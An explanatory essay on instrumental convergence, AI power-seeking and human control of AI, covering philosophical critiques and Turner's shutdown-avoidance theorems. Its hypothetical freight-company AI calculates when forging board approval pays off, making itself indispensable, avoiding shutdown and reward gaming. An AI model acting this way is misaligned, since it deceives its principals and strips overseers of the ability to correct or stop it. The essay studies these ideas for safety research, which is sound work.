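# Instrumental convergence and whether capable AI under human control tends to seek control over its principals

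## The claim, its premises and the words it uses

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals (what they value for its own sake) have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals (what they pursue because it helps with something else). The usual examples are staying in operation, gathering resources and information, and keeping options open. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its best-known statements. Christian Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that many of these examples, perhaps all, are forms of power. This leads to the claim that a highly capable AI that people own or direct will tend to gain control over them, or merge with them, because power helps with almost any goal.

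Suppose a freight company buys an AI to run its operations. In the first year, the AI plans routes and a manager approves each plan. By the fifth year, it sets prices, negotiates with suppliers, decides which drivers to hire and writes the monthly report the board uses to judge the AI's work. The company still owns the system, and the board can still formally switch it off. But the people who used to plan routes have left, and nobody on the board can explain why the AI dropped a supplier in March. Does the AI now control the board by determining what the directors see and what they can realistically refuse? If so, did it seek that control because it was useful, or did the board gradually give it up without the AI seeking it?

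AI experts disagree about how seriously to take this. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would control the Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would fail. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed. Christiano had joined OpenAI's nonprofit board that September, and Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him as saying then that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018 and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagrees. According to Park (2026), in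 a report for the Korean outlet iNews24, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI taking over the world is only science fiction, because present systems are not clever enough to control humanity and progress is too gradual for a dominating AI to appear all at once.

In 1951, before the phrase "artificial intelligence" existed, Alan Turing said that intelligent machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He was partly teasing, and *Irony with a Point*, a study of his remarks, notes that he had in mind intellectuals who fear for their jobs. In another passage from the same year, quoted in Wilks (2019), *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing allowed that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic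 moments", but said they would still feel humbled. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that surpasses every human intellectual activity, including the design of machines, and so could design machines better than itself. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition quoted in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper. In these passages Turing argues from superior ability alone, and Good leaves open whether the machine would be docile. Neither explains why a clever machine might not be. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested one reason. A machine set to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build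 itself more computers. Omohundro and Bostrom turned this kind of reasoning into a general thesis.

### Agents, principals and goals

A *principal* is a person or organisation on whose behalf an AI acts and who has the right to direct, correct or stop it. The word comes from economics, where a principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another and may have interests of its own. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) describes Bostrom's "control problem" as a principal-agent problem, with humanity as the principal and a superintelligent machine as the agent. In the freight company, the principals are the board and, ultimately, the shareholders.

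An *AI agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. Tarsney describes a common kind, the language-model agent, as a loop in which a user states an objective in ordinary language, the language model draws up a plan, and surrounding software carries out the plan and feeds back the results so that the model can revise it. Tarsney's own definition of an agent is stricter, requiring goals in the external world, beliefs about that world, and a disposition to do whatever the agent believes will best achieve the goals. A system could run the loop very competently without meeting this definition.

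The standard theory of rational choice ranks an agent's options by *expected utility*, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the freight AI cares only about punctuality, and values a year by the share of parcels that arrive on time. If it carries on as before, that share will certainly be 0.70. If it asks the board for authority to sign its own warehouse leases, there is an 80% chance that the board agrees, which would raise the share to 0.90, and a 20% chance that the board refuses after weeks have been wasted, which would lower it to 0.50. The expected utility of asking is therefore 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82, which is more than 0.70, so an agent that maximises expected utility asks. The authority is an instrumental goal because the AI wants it only as a means to punctuality, and it would also be an instrumental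 goal for many other final goals that require warehouse space.

This calculation does not restrict what the agent values, but it does assume that the agent meets a demanding standard of consistency, which Tarsney calls "undeniably a substantive assumption". Some theorists defend this assumption by arguing that heavy optimisation will push any agent towards maximising expected utility, because agents that fail to do so expose themselves to sure losses. Tarsney adopts the assumption but is sceptical of this defence.

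Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing a table of values into it. A program runs the system on many tasks, scores its behaviour, and adjusts the numbers inside it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most for agents, the score is called *reward*. Reward shapes the system's behaviour, but the finished system's goal is not necessarily reward or what the engineers meant reward to measure. If the freight AI earned reward whenever a driver marked a parcel as on time, it might come to pursue on-time delivery, on-time marks in a database, or no very stable goal.

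An AI is *misaligned* if it has goals or behaves in ways that its principals did not intend and would not want. A freight AI that pursues the marks is misaligned even if parcels mostly arrive on time. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a similar concern from Christiano, that training rewards models for high scores and not for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

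### Control, ownership and alignment

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, gives the most usable definition of control in *Control Inversion*, a 2025 paper. Its thesis, in the summary by Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, is that increasingly capable AI will absorb power from people instead of granting it. Meaningful human control, for Aguirre, takes five properties: comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioural boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown. Applied to the freight company, they come to this:

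- Comprehensibility: the board can find out what the AI is doing and why it dropped the supplier.
- Goal modification: the board can change what the AI works towards, say from growth to safety.
- Behavioural boundaries: the AI stays within limits that the board lays down, such as a ceiling on the contracts it may sign.
- Decision override: the board can reverse a particular decision and have the reversal stick.
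- Emergency shutdown: the board can stop the whole system.

All five come in degrees, and a board may keep some and lose others. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, treats comprehension and instruction as separate from control. It reserves the word "control" for the ability to retain or regain command of a situation when people can no longer understand or instruct the system in the normal way. On that view, override and shutdown matter most, because they have to work when the others fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds two requirements under the heading of interruptibility, that operators be able to reverse an agent's actions as well as halt them and that the agent be unable to tamper with the mechanism. The second requirement matters because a board has very little control if the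 AI can disable the stop button.

An organisation can legally own an AI system for years after losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. The right to shut the system down is of little use to a freight company that cannot deliver parcels without it and cannot survive without deliveries. *Human Control* (2023) finds the same gap in a formal model of shutdown, where a vigilant human is one who requests shutdown whenever it is needed. An agent can ensure that the human is vigilant, obey every shutdown instruction, and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because even a vigilant human need not request shutdown once it would do serious harm.

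Alignment concerns what the AI aims at, whereas control concerns what the principals can do if they dislike the aim or its results. A well-aligned AI that nobody could stop would serve the board only while its goals stayed good, while a misaligned AI under firm control would cause expense and trouble, but the board could stop it. Some writers think control over the AI is the wrong focus. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control without mentioning AI, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could remain in control of what they care about, such as a steady supply of food, without directly controlling the AI systems involved. That is a fair account of why control matters, but the claim about power-seeking AI concerns the narrower relation between an AI and the people with the right to direct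 it.

### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument for the claim has five premises.

- **Convergence.** Power helps with most final goals, so capable agents pursue it.
- **Rivalry.** For an AI with principals, gaining power means gaining it over them.
- **Opportunity.** Such an AI will have chances to gain power, and the attempt will be worth its risks.
- **Goal-directedness.** Highly capable AI systems act on goals.
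- **Divergence.** Those goals differ from what the principals want.

If all five hold, a highly capable AI will tend to seek control over its principals, and a sufficiently capable one will tend to get it.

Power here is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Bales gives money and command of general-purpose technology as examples in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Convergence infers a claim about behaviour from a claim about usefulness, and it depends heavily on that inference. Philosophers have attacked both claims. Tarsney reports that Dmitri Gallow accepts some convergent instrumental goals but doubts that power is one of them, and that David Thorstad finds that the formal arguments for power-seeking do not establish what their proponents think they do. Tarsney defends a limited version of the convergence claim.

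Power is often not rivalrous, meaning that one party can gain it without another losing any. This is easy to overlook because the word "power" suggests a gain at someone else's expense. If the freight AI wins a cheaper fuel contract, both the AI and the board have more to work with. Bales accordingly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and treats whether this would leave humans in a worse position as a separate question. The off switch is a harder case because it is a power the board has over the AI, so the AI cannot escape it without the board losing something.

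Opportunity depends on the AI's chance of success. Suppose the freight AI can also forge a director's approval for the leases. If the forgery goes unnoticed, 95% of parcels arrive on time; if the board finds out, it shuts the AI down and the value is zero. Forging beats carrying on as before only if the chance of success is above roughly 74% (0.70 ÷ 0.95), and it beats asking permission only if the chance is above roughly 86% (0.82 ÷ 0.95). An honest route to more authority therefore makes the dishonest one less attractive, even to an agent with no scruples. Joseph Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that classic treatments of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over very easily, and by many different paths. Without that assumption, the trade-offs become much more complicated. LeCun's remark that present systems are not clever enough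 to control humanity is also, in effect, a denial of Opportunity.

AI systems may be goal-directed more because agents are commercially useful than because intelligence requires agency. Tarsney concedes that a system with great cognitive ability does not obviously have to be an agent, but people will probably build agents anyway, because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace paid labour.

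Two claims are usually given in support of Divergence. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so making a system more intelligent does not by itself make it benevolent. The second is that alignment is difficult, or at least that developers struggle to be confident they have succeeded before they release a system and give it room to act. Tarsney thinks it unclear whether alignment will prove hard, and so does not say how much weight the whole argument deserves. The divergence need not be large, though. An AI could share all the board's wishes about freight but give no weight to the board remaining in charge, and on most days nobody would notice the difference.

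The conclusion is about control, not extinction. Tarsney's version of the argument adds the premise that a superhuman AI which values power instrumentally would endanger humanity as a whole. Someone could accept all five premises above and still dispute this additional one.

### Seizure, delegation and merger

Principals can lose control of an AI in more than one way, and the five premises are relevant to only some of them. In a *seizure*, the AI acts to get control, for example by forging the approval, hiding the report or copying itself to where the board can't reach it. Seizure is the outcome the argument predicts, and the prediction depends on all five premises.

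*Delegation* means that people hand decisions to an AI that has not tried to take them. It requires only that each transfer look worthwhile to the people who make it. Chin and colleagues stress that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without an AI gaining it, and that systems far below superintelligence can cause this. Completely refuting Convergence would not affect that possibility. Delegation could fully explain the freight company's fifth year, even if the AI only ever sought to deliver parcels on time.

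A company's board may find it hard to tell whether it gave an AI control or the AI took it. The AI may have become indispensable because it aimed to, or because it did its job well while the company let its planners go. In both cases, the company's right to shut it down has little practical value. The remedies differ because a company that delegated too much can retrain its staff and take decisions back, while an AI that sought its position has a reason to resist.

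A *merger* is a joining of people and AI so close that it no longer makes sense to ask which of them controls the other. Good (1962) made a parallel point about machines alone, that once they exchange information closely enough, whether to count them as one or as many is only "a matter of definition". A director and an AI might merge in this way if the director formed every business judgement in continuous exchange with the AI and could not say afterwards which of them had reached it. The five premises give no particular reason to expect a merger. An agent seeking power might find it useful to merge with its principals, or might find them a burden, so the words "or merge with them" in the original claim need separate support.

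## What instrumental convergence says and does not say

The Convergence premise goes back to Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, which opens with a chess-playing robot. Omohundro argued that unless its designers took special care, such a robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other computers and take resources that people needed. These aims would follow from the aim of winning at chess, without any programmer adding them, because a robot wins more games if it is running and has plenty of computing power.

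Omohundro listed six tendencies of this kind, which he called drives, and expected to find them in any advanced AI whose designers had not deliberately counteracted them. Such an AI would try to improve itself and to become rational, in the sense of maximising expected utility. It would protect its utility function (the scale on which it ranks outcomes) from alteration, and would avoid "counterfeit utility", a high reading on that scale without the outcomes that should produce it. It would also defend itself, and would acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, accepts the underlying idea but objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. His example is filing a tax return, which most people in modern societies have good instrumental reasons to do but no drive to do.

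### Any goal, similar means

Bostrom starts from the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could therefore be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. The thesis allows that some goals are irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom answers that the man could still be an excellent planner.

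The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an AI could have, so it doesn't tell us how likely a sand-counting machine is. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires might be a random draw from all possible desires, but thinks there is a fair worry about this assumption, which is that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless alternatives.

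Bostrom uses convergence to predict some of a superintelligent machine's behaviour, even if the machine could want anything. He names five convergent goals: preserving itself, preserving its goals, improving its cognition, improving its technology and acquiring resources.

An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. It has a similar reason to keep its present final goals, because a future self with different goals would work toward those instead. For software, Bostrom considers preserving goals more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops. He allows that an agent might still change its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, or discard part of them because storing that part takes more resources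 than its likely effect justifies. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, disputes that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all.

Cognitive enhancement helps an agent reason better and so make better decisions. But reasoning uses time and storage, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need to do much of it. Bostrom illustrates a reduced need for cognition with the sea squirt, which swims as a larva, then attaches itself to a rock and digests part of its brain. Better technology lets an agent turn the same inputs into more of what it values, but the agent must first spend resources developing the technology and learning to use it.

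Almost any physical project uses resources, as do the backups and defences that protect it. Bostrom expects that a technologically mature agent, which could send out self-replicating spacecraft, would acquire resources so easily that it would keep expanding even if each addition brought only a small benefit. He makes this case mainly for an agent with no serious rivals. Agents competing with others of similar power may find expansion not worthwhile, and he concedes that nobody yet fully understands how the strategic considerations would work out.

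### From useful to pursued

In his one-sentence statement of the convergence thesis, Bostrom infers how agents are likely to behave from what would be useful to them. He says that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* repeats the sentence almost unchanged.

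Gallow distinguishes two theses. The *convergent instrumental value thesis* is that power, technology, resources and so on would probably be instrumentally valuable to a superintelligent agent. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that it will probably be instrumentally rational for the agent to pursue them. Forecasting what an AI will do requires the second thesis, and Gallow denies that it follows from the first. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take more time than the money is worth and would probably fail. People often blur the difference by arguing that an AI "will be incentivised" to get resources, which can mean either that resources would be useful to it or that pursuing them would be rational.

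The first thesis can also be trivially true. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrificing anything, then power is useful to everyone by definition. Gallow points out that birthday candles would be useful in the same way if having them required no sacrifice. Power in this sense also depends on the agent's ends, so the definition doesn't imply that humanity loses when an AI gains power. If power instead means having more options, the thesis is not trivial but may be false, because choosing among many options takes effort and having more options than other people can make them resentful.

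A common reply is that a superintelligent agent could get wealth and technology much more easily than people do, so it would pursue them whenever they were useful. Gallow answers that the drawbacks of getting them are things the agent does not want, so anyone who assumes those drawbacks will be small has assumed something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis does not allow. This seems only half right, because how many hours a project takes and how likely it is to fail depend partly on ability, and greater ability should reduce both. How much an hour's delay matters does depend on what the agent wants.

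Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the ground into three claims, each harder to establish than the one before.

- **Goal Realization:** there are several things that would raise the chance of an agent's final goal being realised, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things.
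- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Gallow's billionaire is put off by the effort and the odds, but Thorstad's main example removes both obstacles. Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals need not sacrifice the rest to the one that power would serve best. The step to the third claim is a matter of degree. Most people want to be paid, few would rob a bank for money, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, partly because most find the prospect unattractive.

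In the freight company example, a mild dislike of overriding the board can change whether the AI forges the board's approval to sign leases, even though the leases remain just as useful for punctuality. Asking for approval was worth 0.82 to the AI, and forging it was worth 0.95 if the forgery went unnoticed and nothing otherwise. Suppose the forgery has a 95% chance of going unnoticed. An AI that cares only about punctuality values forging at 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, so it forges. If it also dislikes overriding the board as much as it dislikes ten parcels in every hundred arriving late, forging is worth 0.95 × (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.81, so it asks. If it dislikes overriding the board only half as much, forging is worth 0.86, so it forges.

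So an AI needs to be misaligned in a particular way before the third claim applies to it. Thorstad notes that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned on common definitions, but nobody would need to fear it. Thorstad calls the dangerous kinds of misalignment *catastrophic underweighting*, where an agent treats human disempowerment as far less bad than it is, and *rapid swamping*, where an agent values some other goal so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the badness of disempowerment. Rapid swamping would occur in a freight AI that valued the total number of parcels delivered, without limit, while its dislike of overriding the board stayed fixed, because a large enough delivery network would eventually outweigh that dislike.

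Thorstad doubts that training will go wrong on this scale. Known failures mostly involve simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. Language models understand what people mean much better than such systems do. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise what was wrong with the plan, which early writers did not always take for granted. But it is weak evidence of how a system would act, since a system can describe a moral objection accurately without giving it much weight.

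### Milk, paperclips and two buttons

Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Making itself smarter, inventing technology or hoarding resources would delay the milk, so it would be irrational for this agent to do any of them.

Another of Gallow's agents repeatedly faces two buttons and wants only to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing the left button changes its goal to pressing the right one as often as possible, and pressing the right button changes the goal back. If the agent presses left, it will next want to press right, which restores its original goal, so over ten turns it presses left five times. Protecting its original goal would mean never pressing left, so the agent best achieves that goal by letting it change.

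These cases are consistent with Bostrom's claim, which is only that convergence holds for a wide range of goals and situations. Gallow agrees, and proves that exceptions always exist, because whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one. The important question is how common the exceptions are, which Gallow studies by asking what an agent with randomly chosen desires would probably do.

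A modest goal does not guarantee that an agent will seek few resources, as an example from Bostrom shows. An agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips seems to have a goal as modest as fetching milk. But once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check the count, check again, and build more equipment for further checks. The benefit of each check soon becomes tiny, but that is still enough reason to continue if checking sacrifices nothing the agent cares about and nothing else offers more. The milk agent is restrained because every detour causes delay, which is the one thing it minds.

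### What it is to promote a goal

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions the first half of Bostrom's sentence, which most critics don't dispute. Sharadin reconstructs the argument as follows. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal. So almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them. Nearly everyone accepts the first premise, but whether the second is true depends on what "promotes" means.

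The obvious account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more probable relative to some baseline. Philosophers have proposed several baselines, and Sharadin shows problems with each.

Under one proposal, an action promotes a goal only if it makes success more probable than doing nothing would. Suppose a job applicant will get the post by doing nothing more and will lose it by sending even one follow-up message. Doing nothing clearly promotes the goal, but it can't make success more probable than doing nothing does. Another proposal compares taking the action with not taking it. Suppose an email to the head of department would secure the job, and the applicant would otherwise email the dean, which would also secure it. Emailing the head of department guarantees success, but under this proposal it doesn't promote the goal, because the applicant would have succeeded anyway.

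A third proposal compares the chance of success just after the action with the chance just before. Suppose an academic is 88% likely to publish regularly, 10% likely to publish occasionally and 2% likely never to publish. The chances of tenure in these cases are 95%, 75% and 0.1%, respectively. Before the choice, the chance of tenure is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 91%. Publishing occasionally lowers it to 75%, so under this proposal it counts as working against tenure, although it is much better than never publishing.

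Sharadin prefers to repair the notion of promotion by making it a comparison between two actions. Publishing occasionally promotes getting tenure compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly. On this account, the claim that acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete until it specifies the alternative. For most goals, acquiring resources may well be better than doing nothing, but it need not be better than pursuing the goal directly. Sharadin finds that the main rival accounts, which explain promotion by "fit" instead of probability, do not support Bostrom's conclusion either, and suspects that any dangerous convergent reasons are very weak.

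Defenders of convergence can answer much of this objection by arguing that, for a wide range of goals, gaining power has higher expected utility than the agent's best alternative. But that is a much stronger claim than saying power is useful, and to defend it they would have to account for the costs, risks and competing values that Gallow and Thorstad describe.

### Whether the thesis predicts anything

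Arepo (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, an October post on the online forum LessWrong, that the concept should be abandoned. Arepo finds the term's historical usage so unclear that it may never have made a meaningful prediction about the world, and suspects that nobody can repair the definition. On the best reading Arepo can find, its predictions are much worse than those a good general model of AI behaviour should give. Arepo also counts the idea among sweeping predictions made before there was evidence, which have a poor record, and complains that forecasts of AI takeover still rely on it heavily without saying so.

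The complaint about vagueness is partly justified. The thesis does not quantify "a wide range", "many" or "likely", so if an AI leaves resources alone, a defender can always call it an exception. Bostrom also warns that an agent might pursue convergent goals in ways that would not readily occur to people, which makes the thesis even harder to check against particular events.

Arepo's suspicion that the definition cannot be fixed is less convincing, because Gallow has offered a fix. Suppose an agent has *n* options and we know nothing about its desires. An option counts as convergent if the agent has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it. This chance can be calculated, and some items on Bostrom's list fail the test. The test is also very weak. With ten options, one that the agent has an 11% chance of choosing would qualify. A more useful version might replace "a wide range of goals" with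 the goals that training tends to produce. Testing the thesis would then require evidence about real systems, which is roughly where Arepo thinks the discussion should have started.

### The case as MIRI now puts it

The best-known defenders of the thesis today work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Their current statement of the argument is *Instrumental Convergence*, on the book's website. It starts from the observation that drivers going to different places almost all have to stop for fuel.

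Yudkowsky and Soares assume a superintelligent AI, built with something like present methods, that cares about many strange things, none of which is best achieved by keeping people happy, alive and free. The AI bears humans no malice, but at least some of its preferences are open-ended, so more resources always help and it would gain more from a universe it did not have to share. It would want to survive and to improve itself. It would also want to stop people from building a second superintelligence that might compete with it, and it could have to act early because it does not control when they might build one. It would prefer plans that are more likely to work, which, other things being equal, means fast plans and plans in which other agents make few relevant decisions.

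This last preference matters for principals because a board that can veto a plan is a source of uncertainty, even if it has never vetoed one. But the preference holds only when other things are equal, and trying to remove the veto may be riskier than accepting it. The fuel comparison is also limited. Drivers buy modest amounts of fuel and don't try to take over the filling station, so they illustrate only Goal Realization and a mild form of Goal Pursuit. To conclude that an AI would take everything, the argument also relies on the AI having open-ended preferences, being indifferent to people and being able to win.

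In Thorstad's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares assume an agent that severely underweights human disempowerment. Their reasons for expecting such an agent concern training and belong to the Divergence premise. *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), accordingly makes a separate claim that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Yudkowsky and Soares also stress the "almost" in "almost any goal", since they think an AI that deeply cared about people is possible.

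Some defenders go further and say the danger lies in the world itself. Zack Davis, a writer on AI risk, called convergence a fact about "the space of possible plans", not about AI psychology. A thought experiment in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online reference article, makes this view appealing. Explorers on a distant planet find a huge structure of metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. They don't know its purpose, but they conclude that intelligent beings built it, because moving energy efficiently is useful for so many different purposes.

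The explorers reason soundly from the machine to its builders. To forecast what AI will do, we have to reason from the builders to the machine, which requires knowing how often intelligent beings with various goals build such things. The explorers' discovery can't tell us this, because beings that never wanted to build one would have left nothing to find. Alexander Turner, whose doctoral thesis was on where convergence comes from, makes a related criticism in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. Turner argues that nobody can predict bad outcomes from an AI without some view of how it selects its plans, which may involve goals, rules of thumb or a search procedure. Even if most plans that would succeed at some hard task were dangerous, an AI might not choose among them in a way that made the dangerous ones likely. Turner does not claim that advanced AI is safe.

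### What the claim about principals needs

The claim that AI tends to seek control over its principals requires a convergence thesis stronger than Goal Pursuit, but not as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A freight AI that pursued resources by negotiating cheaper fuel would satisfy Goal Pursuit while leaving the board fully in charge. If it took over the company instead, that would support the claim, even though humanity would not be in danger.

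Neither of the original lists includes control over people, but an agent could have reason to seek such control to protect itself. Bostrom holds that an agent with a goal such as calculating the digits of pi would often have reason to remove threats to itself and its goals. Principals who can switch an AI off or retrain it are such a threat. He adds that such an agent might cooperate as long as that served its goal, and stop once it expected to do better otherwise.

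A version strong enough to support the claim would therefore be roughly that, for many of the final goals highly capable AI systems are likely to have, and in many of the situations they are likely to meet, trying to gain control over their principals has higher expected utility than any alternative. The alternatives must include asking permission and leaving the principals in charge, as well as doing nothing. The expected utilities must account for the chance of failure and any weight the AI gives to its principals' authority for its own sake. For example, if the freight AI treats overriding the board as being as bad as ten late parcels in a hundred, forging needs about a 96% chance of success to beat asking, up from about 86%.

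## Power-seeking theorems for optimal and trained agents

Since 2016, several researchers have tried to prove versions of the convergence thesis mathematically instead of arguing for it from examples. The best-known proofs are by Alexander Turner and co-authors. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments, most goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. The implications for real AI depend on how the proof defines "power" and "most", and on what it assumes about agents and their goals.

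### Markov decision processes

The proof models the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The agent is always in some *state* and chooses among *actions*. The next state, or the probability of each possible next state, depends only on the current state and the action. Each state has a *reward*, a number that measures how good it is for the agent to be there. A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for every state.

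The *discount rate* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. When γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). When γ is 0.99, it counts about 90% as much. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards.

In this model, a goal is a reward function, which assigns a reward to each state. Suppose the freight AI can either shut itself down, which puts it in a state it can never leave, or continue to a junction, where it commits permanently to one of *k* lines of business, such as parcels or furniture. If shutdown has the highest reward, an optimal AI that cares enough about the future will shut itself down. The theorems are about how common such goals are.

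### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues follow a philosophical tradition in which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by how well an optimal agent would do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward of state s, and V*(s) is the total discounted reward from s onwards under an optimal policy. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. E is the average over reward functions. The fraction in front rescales the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

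Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. In the shutdown state, the freight AI collects a reward R at every step forever. The discounted total is R/(1 − γ), subtracting the first R leaves γR/(1 − γ), and rescaling by (1 − γ)/γ gives R. The average of R is 1/2, so the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2. At the junction, the AI picks the line of business with the highest reward. With *k* lines to choose from, the same calculation gives the average of the highest of *k* rewards, which is k/(k + 1). The junction therefore has a POWER of 2/3 with two lines of business and 9/10 with nine.

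The same fraction, k/(k + 1), is approximately the probability that an optimal AI avoids shutdown when γ is close to 1. The AI passes through the junction only once, so the junction's reward hardly matters, and the AI compares the lasting states. There are *k* + 1 of these, including shutdown, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward. For any γ, the exact probability is (1 − γ)/2 + γk/(k + 1). With nine lines of business, that is about 0.90 when γ is 0.99 and 0.70 when γ is 0.5. It falls towards 1/2 as γ approaches 0, because an AI that looks only one step ahead has no use for later options.

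### What "most goals" means

Turner and colleagues wanted results that did not depend on random rewards. They start from any reward function and count its permutations, which are the ways of giving the same rewards to different states. Suppose there are two lines of business, and the three lasting states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0. There are six permutations:

| Shutdown | Parcels | Furniture | What an optimal AI does (γ near 1) |
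|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | shuts down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | shuts down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | carries on, to parcels |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | carries on, to parcels |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | carries on, to furniture |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | carries on, to furniture |

The AI carries on in four cases out of six, which is *k*/(*k* + 1) for *k* = 2. In the paper, "most" reward functions favour one option over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first option as favour the second. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the first option can never lose. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because it allows ties. However, they prove that the first option wins at least one such vote if it offers something extra that would be best for some goal.

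Suppose the AI must move either to a northern depot, which leads to two possible contracts, or to a southern depot, which leads to three others. The first of the two main theorems is that states with more options have more POWER, so the southern depot has at least as much POWER as the northern one for most reward functions. The second is that keeping options open tends to be optimal, so going south is optimal for most reward functions.

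Both proofs start with any reward function that makes north better. They swap the rewards of the two depots, and swap the rewards of the two northern contracts with those of two southern ones. The south now offers everything the north used to offer, so the AI prefers to go south. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so each one that favors the north has its own counterpart that favors the south.

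This swap does not quite work for shutdown, because the AI reaches a line of business one step later than it would reach the shutdown state. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future, which corresponds to setting γ to 1. That average depends only on where the agent ends up. If the agent can reach several lasting states, it tends not to end up in any particular one. Because it cannot leave the shutdown state, it can avoid ending up there only by never entering. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost puts the player in a permanent "game over" state. Avoiding the ghost is best under most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own scoring.

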